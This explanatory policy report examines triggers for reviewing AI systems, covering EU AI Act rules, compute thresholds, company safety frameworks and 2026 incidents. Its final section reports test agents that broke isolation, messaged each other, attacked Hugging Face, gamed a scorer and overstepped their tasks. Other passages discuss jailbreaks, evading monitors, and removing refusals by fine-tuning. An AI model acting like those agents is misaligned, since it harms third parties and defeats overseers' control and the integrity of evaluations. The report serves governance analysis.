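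The office could manage that. Getting people to report new uses is harder, because they may not realise they have found one. The caseworker in April, for example, thought of the request as an email rather than a new use.

Deployers also know little about the model itself. The Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may not give banks their code, data or methods, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it virtually impossible to test the integrity of the data behind a large general-purpose model. The welfare office can check Osprey's answers on 200 old claims against the correct ones, but it can't find out whether Osprey learned the eligibility rules from this year's regulations or from an out-of-date forum post. It therefore can't tell which kinds of claim Osprey is likely to get wrong.

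For some uses, the deployer is the person who intends harm. A criminal who asks Osprey for malicious code will not submit that use for review, so the developer has to examine such abilities itself before it gives anyone access.

### Forbidding uses by contract

Developers already forbid some uses in their terms of use and require human review for others. In the EU, whether such a ban changes a system's legal status depends on how the developer presents the system.

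The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a complete system, such as Osprey with its chat window and tools, while other rules apply to the model inside it. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", the use that its provider (usually the company that developed it) describes in instructions, advertisements, sales material and technical documents.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, if Osprey's terms banned benefit decisions but its website showed a caseworker clearing claims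 in half the time, the system would still count as high-risk.

This closes an easy loophole, but developers can adapt by removing the smiling caseworker and repeating the ban in every document. The test concerns what a provider writes and shows, so a provider could pass it without checking whether customers obey the ban. The Commission also distinguishes the intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. Microsoft's internal trigger is stricter in this respect because it covers foreseeable misuse as well as use.

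If a customer then ignores the ban, much of the responsibility moves to the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A European welfare office that used Osprey to decide benefits would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as if it had built Osprey.

That is fair, in that the office chose the use. But the office may know too little about how Osprey works to comply with the law. Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to share the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An office that breaks this ban therefore takes on all the duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This should discourage deliberate repurposing, but it doesn't help claimants whose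 office has already repurposed the system without meaning to.

It is also unclear when drift becomes repurposing. The office never decided to let Osprey judge claims. One caseworker asking it to do so hardly seems to change the purpose of the whole system, but a hundred caseworkers asking every week probably would. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The high-risk rules for listed uses won't apply until December 2027.

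The law's list of uses includes decisions about public benefits, but it also leaves out the payment of suppliers' invoices. Connecting Osprey to the payment system would therefore not make it high-risk under that list, even though one bad batch of payments could cost the office more than a year of wrong refusals would.

American Banker argues that a policy telling staff not to use unapproved tools is only an instruction, while governance requires evidence that they follow it and a known consequence if they don't. By that standard, a developer whose usage terms ban benefit decisions but who never checks for them has only given an instruction.

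### Watching what people do with the model

An organisation can look for new uses by reading what people ask the model to do, and escalate when the requests no longer match the uses reviewers approved. It doesn't have to predict new uses or trust people to be honest about their plans.

Suppose the welfare office's staff make 20,000 requests a month, and 100 of them ask Osprey to judge a claim. A reviewer who reads 200 requests at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of those 100, and one who reads 600 has a 95% chance. An automated filter could search all 20,000. If it caught 90% of the requests to judge a claim and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, a reviewer would have about 490 requests to read, 90 of them correctly flagged. At a minute each, that would take about eight hours a month.

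The filter would need to consider the whole request. American Banker suggests reviewing the context of prompts rather than just keywords. Keywords alone would not have been enough for the April request, which contained the word "email" and never mentioned a decision.

The trigger should be a number of cases rather than a share of all requests. Ten benefit decisions would be only 0.05% of the month's requests, but they could leave ten families without money for rent. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework similarly suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The office should also compare each month's requests with the use that reviewers approved in January. If it compared each month only with the one before, it might never report a steady rise from 100 benefit decisions to 120 and then 145.

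The developer and the deployer would notice different things. Osprey's developer could discover that dozens of welfare offices had started doing the same thing, which no single office would know. But the developer might not be able to tell a real claim from a training exercise, and some customers' contracts will stop it from keeping their requests. The office can ask the caseworker whether a claim is real. It should also limit who reads the flagged requests to protect applicants' privacy, since the requests contain their bank statements.

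Monitoring detects a use only after it has begun. That is tolerable for the benefit decisions, because the office can reopen 100 claims and pay what it owes, though some families will have suffered in the meantime. Monitoring is a poor safeguard for payments because the office may never recover the money, so the trigger for those has to fire when someone requests access to the payment system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor requests at all.

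### Counting the computation used in training

A trigger can also be based on the model itself, regardless of how it is used. The most direct kind is a capability threshold, which is crossed when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Lawmakers also wanted a figure they could check without agreeing on a test, so they chose the amount of computation used to train the model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which trigger extra duties for systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times as high, at 10^26.

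A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. If Osprey has 300 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 2.2 × 10^25. That total would be above the EU's threshold but only about a fifth of California's.

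Training computation is a reasonable proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate the amount before training starts, so the trigger can apply before anyone has a model to misuse. A computation threshold doesn't require anyone to predict what customers will do, and it leaves much less room for argument than a phrase like "principal basis". It also spares small companies, which can't afford that much computation.

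But the proxy has become less reliable as developers have found other ways to make models more capable.

**Extra computation at the time of use.** A model can do better if it works through a problem at length or tries many times. Suppose a model called Osprey writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts, and the attacker can check automatically which ones work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Repeated attempts make an unreliable ability dependable without any further training.

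**Later training.** A fairly small amount of extra training can add a great deal of ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason through problems. It published the resulting model, R1, in January 2025 and found it comparable to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3.

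California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards its total, which is sensible but makes little difference when that training uses so little computation. The EU has a similar difficulty with customers who modify a model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model should normally take on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For Osprey, that would be about 7 × 10^24 operations. The invented property firm that fine-tuned Osprey to rank tenants would have used a tiny fraction of that, and so would a criminal who fine-tuned a published model to stop it refusing requests.

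Through distillation, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers. If the small model has 8 billion parameters and learns from one trillion tokens, its own training takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, or 1/200 of the EU's threshold. It won't match the large model at everything, but it may retain the ability that worried reviewers.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. A threshold of 10^22 would cover the small model along with many research projects. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better remedy, though someone first has to notice what the model can do.

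A compute threshold works best for deciding which developers must test their models thoroughly, because they can't argue that it doesn't apply to them. It doesn't help with later uses, because Osprey's compute figure is 2.2 × 10^25 whether it is drafting an email, refusing a claim or paying an invoice. The welfare office would still need a trigger for the payment system and someone to read the requests.

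## What makes AI developers stop and review?

A compute threshold determines which developers have to test their models, but not what the tests should look for or what should follow from the results. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, address both questions in published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. The three companies disagree about what a developer should do once a model crosses a threshold, and Anthropic changed its position in February 2026.

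### From a threat to a safeguard

The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) date from April 2025 and apparently still applied in November 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach covering training as well as deployment. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training as unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

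OpenAI tracks a threat only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

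Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one from start to finish without human intervention |
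| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

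A High rating in any area requires tight security to prevent theft of the model. If the rating is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its test environment or get past its monitors could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

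The first threshold in the table, for example, concerns the threat that someone with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known pathogen. Testers ask the model for help with each of five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen, including how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker might manage to do the same.

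OpenAI first runs automated tests, and decides in advance what score suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then reads a report on the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a study in a real laboratory. The panel isn't bound by the score, which is sensible because a high score can come from test answers in the training data. This happened when Osprey, the invented assistant, solved hacking exercises whose solutions were online. But the same discretion would let a panel under pressure dismiss an accurate score.

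OpenAI also treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, adds that the company has treated some models as over a threshold only because it couldn't rule out that they were.

If the model is over the threshold, the panel considers the safeguards. For misuse, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument: that people can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

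The first two arguments depend on each other. Suppose making a weapon takes 12 pieces of advice, Osprey refuses 90% of requests for each, and a monitor has an independent 3% chance of flagging each request. A criminal who has to keep rephrasing will need about 120 requests to get all 12 answers, and the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.97^120, or 97%. A criminal who finds a jailbreak (a trick that stops the model refusing) needs only 12 requests, and the chance of a flag falls to 31%. A company that tested the monitor only against criminals without a jailbreak would greatly overestimate its chance of catching one who has it.

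Neither figure would settle whether OpenAI's rules allow Osprey's release, because those rules only require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure the company has to be, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems fair for misuse, because a company can follow the whole procedure and still release a model based on the 31%.

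The Critical level looks stricter. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified those measures, even before implementing them, though elsewhere it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In April 2025, the company had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the first Critical model, based on its cybersecurity capabilities, before the update was finished. A developer that doesn't define its strictest response until it is needed will have to do so when the model is already finished or nearly finished.

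### When OpenAI tests again

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including a significant agent that only its own staff use
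- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer fit
- small updates and distilled models that turn out to be much more capable than expected.

The third example is the most useful because it is based on whether the old evidence still holds, rather than how much the model has changed. If Osprey's reviewers had tested its safeguards on the assumption that customers couldn't retrain it, allowing fine-tuning would reopen the review even though the model was identical. The review would reopen once for the feature, not each time a customer such as the property firm fine-tuned its own copy.

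In the fourth example, OpenAI can learn that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable only by testing it. But it ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures on models that it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Someone therefore has to run at least a quick test even on updates that aren't expected to make much difference to capability.

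The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document provides for lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which may include the release of an updated model or any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The results can lead to more safeguards or an update to the model's safety report. The commitment is weak, because OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests.

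For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also updates the safety report when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. More training, a riskier use, a new connection to OpenAI's other systems or a serious incident could do this.

Every six months, whatever has happened, the company must decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if:

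1. the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
3. the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed under the EU code's rules.

The second exception is the weakest, because releases get delayed and customers often keep using the old model after a new one appears. A developer could fix this by letting the exception lapse if the new model hasn't arrived after a month. The first exception depends only on capabilities, so a model that had gained 50 million users or a new set of tools could go through the six-month check without triggering a review. OpenAI would then rely on its staff to notice that the new use had increased the risk.

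The two documents also define serious harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that killed 300 people would fall under the first but not the second. OpenAI acknowledges this difference and explains that its own framework needn't use the same definitions as the law.

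### Anthropic reports on a schedule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets thresholds for four situations. In the first, AI helps people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In the second, it replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new kinds. In the third, people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. In the fourth, AI automates research.

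Unlike OpenAI's, the third threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. A model could cross the threshold without changing if the company gave it more access and relied on it more, for example by letting it write the tests for its own successor.

The threshold for automated research has proved the hardest to define. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or looks set to, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computation and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Making two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

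In July Anthropic clarified that AI speeding up research isn't enough to cross the threshold if overall progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed the annual gain from ninefold to fourfold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would account for more than half the gain, yet the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the two forces could keep offsetting each other, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This makes sense for a threshold about speed, but a company in that position would still depend on its models for much of its research, and would have to rely on the separate sabotage threshold to catch the danger of that dependence.

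These thresholds no longer set off a fixed list of safeguards. What Anthropic promises is mainly to publish an analysis at certain times.

| What happens | What Anthropic publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A Risk Report on all its public models and its riskier internal ones | Every three to six months |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | On release |
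| It determines that an internal model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks significantly greater than those it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | Within 30 days |
| It uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Coverage of that model in a Risk Report | In the next regular report |

Anthropic sensibly compares each new model with the last one it analysed, so small changes add up, as they do under the EU's rules for insurers. If it released three models in a row without analysing them, it would compare the third with the last model it had analysed, rather than with the second.

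The 30-day period starts when a developer determines that a model is riskier than anything it has reported, which may be weeks after staff begin using the model. If a developer gives a model to its staff on 1 March and makes this determination on 10 April, it has until 10 May to publish, by which time staff will have been using the model for 70 days. The rule would be stronger if the determination itself had a deadline, such as two weeks after staff first get access.

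The final row of the table gives Anthropic less discretion, because the company must include any model that it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it thinks the model is harmless. Employees can more easily establish whether a model is running experiments without people than whether its risks "significantly exceed" those of another model. But a regular report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that began autonomous research the day after that date might not be covered until the next report, which could be six months away, unless Anthropic judged it risky enough for a separate analysis.

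Each report must set out the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also review decisions it made between reports to use riskier models internally. This makes a hurried decision harder to forget, though the review comes after the decision has been made.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

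Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds had a stricter consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The previous version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

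Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, gave this up. For each threshold, the policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and the usually more demanding safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide safeguards.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so one company's pause removes only its own share. If less careful rivals carry on, they set the pace of development, while the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

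The argument depends on how much riskier the other developers would become. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the combined chance falls to 3.9%. For the pause to do net harm, the chance for each of the other four would have to rise by about a quarter, to above 1.25%. That could happen if the company that paused had been producing safety methods that everyone else used, or if its customers moved to a more reckless rival. A pause could also lower the other developers' risk, if it alarmed governments or made it easier for a second company to stop. Anthropic doesn't estimate either effect.

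Critics have treated the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

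A stronger complaint is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter, when outsiders had most reason to rely on it. A company gives up nothing by promising to pause while its models are harmless. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and withdrawing it openly at least lets governments stop counting on it.

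Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a model above the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

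Developers keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A trigger that requires a company to be sure about its rivals' secrets will therefore seldom take effect.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement is the most useful condition because it would let outsiders know that competition had lowered the standard.

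### Who can move the threshold?

AI developers can rewrite their own policies on what triggers a review, whereas an insurer in the EU needs its supervisor's approval to change the policy that defines which changes to its risk model count as major. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

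Anthropic's published change log shows how often thresholds move as models approach them. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt unaided as a reason for stronger safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for further tests. It explained that the level of ability it had first chosen didn't warrant the stronger safeguards. The same revision extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

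A company can have good reasons for changing its thresholds. The first ones were guesses, and never correcting them would waste reviewers' time. Some changes have also tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But a company that moves a threshold just before a model reaches it has avoided a review, even if its reasons are good. It could reduce the temptation to do this by applying the old threshold to any model already in training.

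### Google DeepMind's warning levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company tests for early warnings so that it has time to respond before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. That revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

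Google DeepMind's approach is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, because its threshold leads to a decision about a particular model rather than to a regular report. Unlike OpenAI's, its list of dangers includes harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings on a scale that causes severe harm.

### What lawmakers require

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act drew on these frameworks.

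The European Commission's code of practice gives the longest list of trigger points for lighter tests: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute and affordances. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, so a developer that let a model run ten times as long on each answer could trigger a test without retraining it. OpenAI's version lists only updated models and changes in risk, which is vaguer and harder for an outsider to check.

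California applies SB 53 when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

- include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played in it
- publish a safety framework and review it every year
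- send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer that updates its model every three weeks must decide for itself which updates need a new report. No one has to approve the release, so a company can publish its report and launch the model at the same time.

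New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and happen whether or not a developer admits that a modification was substantial. However, a model could be released, widely used and withdrawn between audits.

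### Harms that fall below the threshold

None of these thresholds would have flagged the property firm's use of Osprey to rank 400,000 rental applications. Under OpenAI's five criteria, the risk of unfair rankings is plausible and measurable, but it is neither severe enough nor new enough for OpenAI to track. Unfair rankings don't kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and landlords could already buy tenant-scoring software in 2021.

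The first version of OpenAI's framework also had a Critical threshold for persuasion, meaning content that could sway almost anyone. The 2025 version removed the category because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and pointed to its ban on political manipulation and its monitoring of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society had a part to play but found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". Thezvi also consulted OpenAI's own model o3 and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

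OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again because of the EU's code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it as one of four systemic risks, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no risk levels for it. The company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

There is a good case for keeping these frameworks narrow. A panel that had to consider every possible unfairness would have less time for bioweapons, and whether a model treats tenants fairly depends heavily on how a landlord uses it. Anthropic says it wants its framework to stay focused on catastrophic risks and that it deals with other harms through its usage policy and research. But usage policies put the duty on the customer. If an update made Osprey worse at judging applicants with foreign names, each customer would have to discover the problem separately, and most wouldn't look for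 it.

A developer could test for this once for all its customers. Suppose it has each new version score 1,000 pairs of rental applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The two scores differed by more than five points in 20 pairs for the last reviewed version, and in 90 for the new one. The developer can see that something has gone wrong without knowing who its customers are, and it could set a limit, say 40 pairs, that reopens the review of the model itself. The test would stop a bad update from reaching every customer unnoticed, though it wouldn't prove that any customer's product was fair.

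### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

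Almost all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or establish a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The first failing is easy to miss because the frameworks contain many numbers. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths sets a threshold for how severe an event must be, but not for how likely it must be before the company refuses to release a model. A numerical limit would need both, such as a chance below one in 100,000 a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. Nuclear regulators use such limits, but they have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. An AI developer would have to guess at first, though even a guess would let outsiders ask how the company reached it.

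The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful developer with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. The scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's new version would probably gain points for its regular reports and lose points for no longer promising a pause.

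## What happened when developers' triggers fired in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI acted under a written threshold, while Anthropic seems to have relied on its own judgement. Between the two decisions, Anthropic took two models offline for almost three weeks because of a US government order, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

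### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

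Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could then repair flaws before attackers got similar tools.

The announcement cites no threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and none in the policy's July version covers helping criminals to hack. A judgement like this can catch a danger that a policy's drafters left out. But outsiders can't predict whether the company would make the same judgement next time, when a rival might be about to launch.

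Anthropic later extended access to more organisations, many of which maintain software that others rely on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* justifies this by the damage an attack on them could do, estimating that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners were getting a tool to protect their users, so their wide reach was a reason to expand access, although wide reach usually calls for more caution. The argument is sound as long as each partner guards its access well, since each new partner is another place where a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse the model.

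### Fable 5 goes public, then offline

In April, Anthropic said it could not offer models of this class widely until it had safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it judged its safeguards good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had expanded access from a handful of organisations to everyone.

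The main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the classifiers also catch harmless requests but affect under 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, only to its existing security partners.

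Anthropic had reasonable evidence for the release. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 refused every harmful single request about cyberattacks, even with one of 30 publicly known tricks added. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such tricks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely. The tests support that more modest aim, though the institute's progress was a good reason to give its testers longer before the release.

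Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement at the time, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order was a false alarm, because bypassing the safeguards gave people only abilities they could already get elsewhere.

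Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

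The government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify government action. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Officials might still have wanted to act, but they would have had to explain why a jailbreak with a low score justified cutting off every user.

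In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. These levels give it an option it lacked in April, between opening access to the public and limiting it to a hand-picked list.

### An attack during a test

A trigger tied to release can't prevent harm during pre-release testing. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

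*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Activity fell sharply the next day when many runs ended, and the investigators don't know why so many stopped at once.

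Many of these agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

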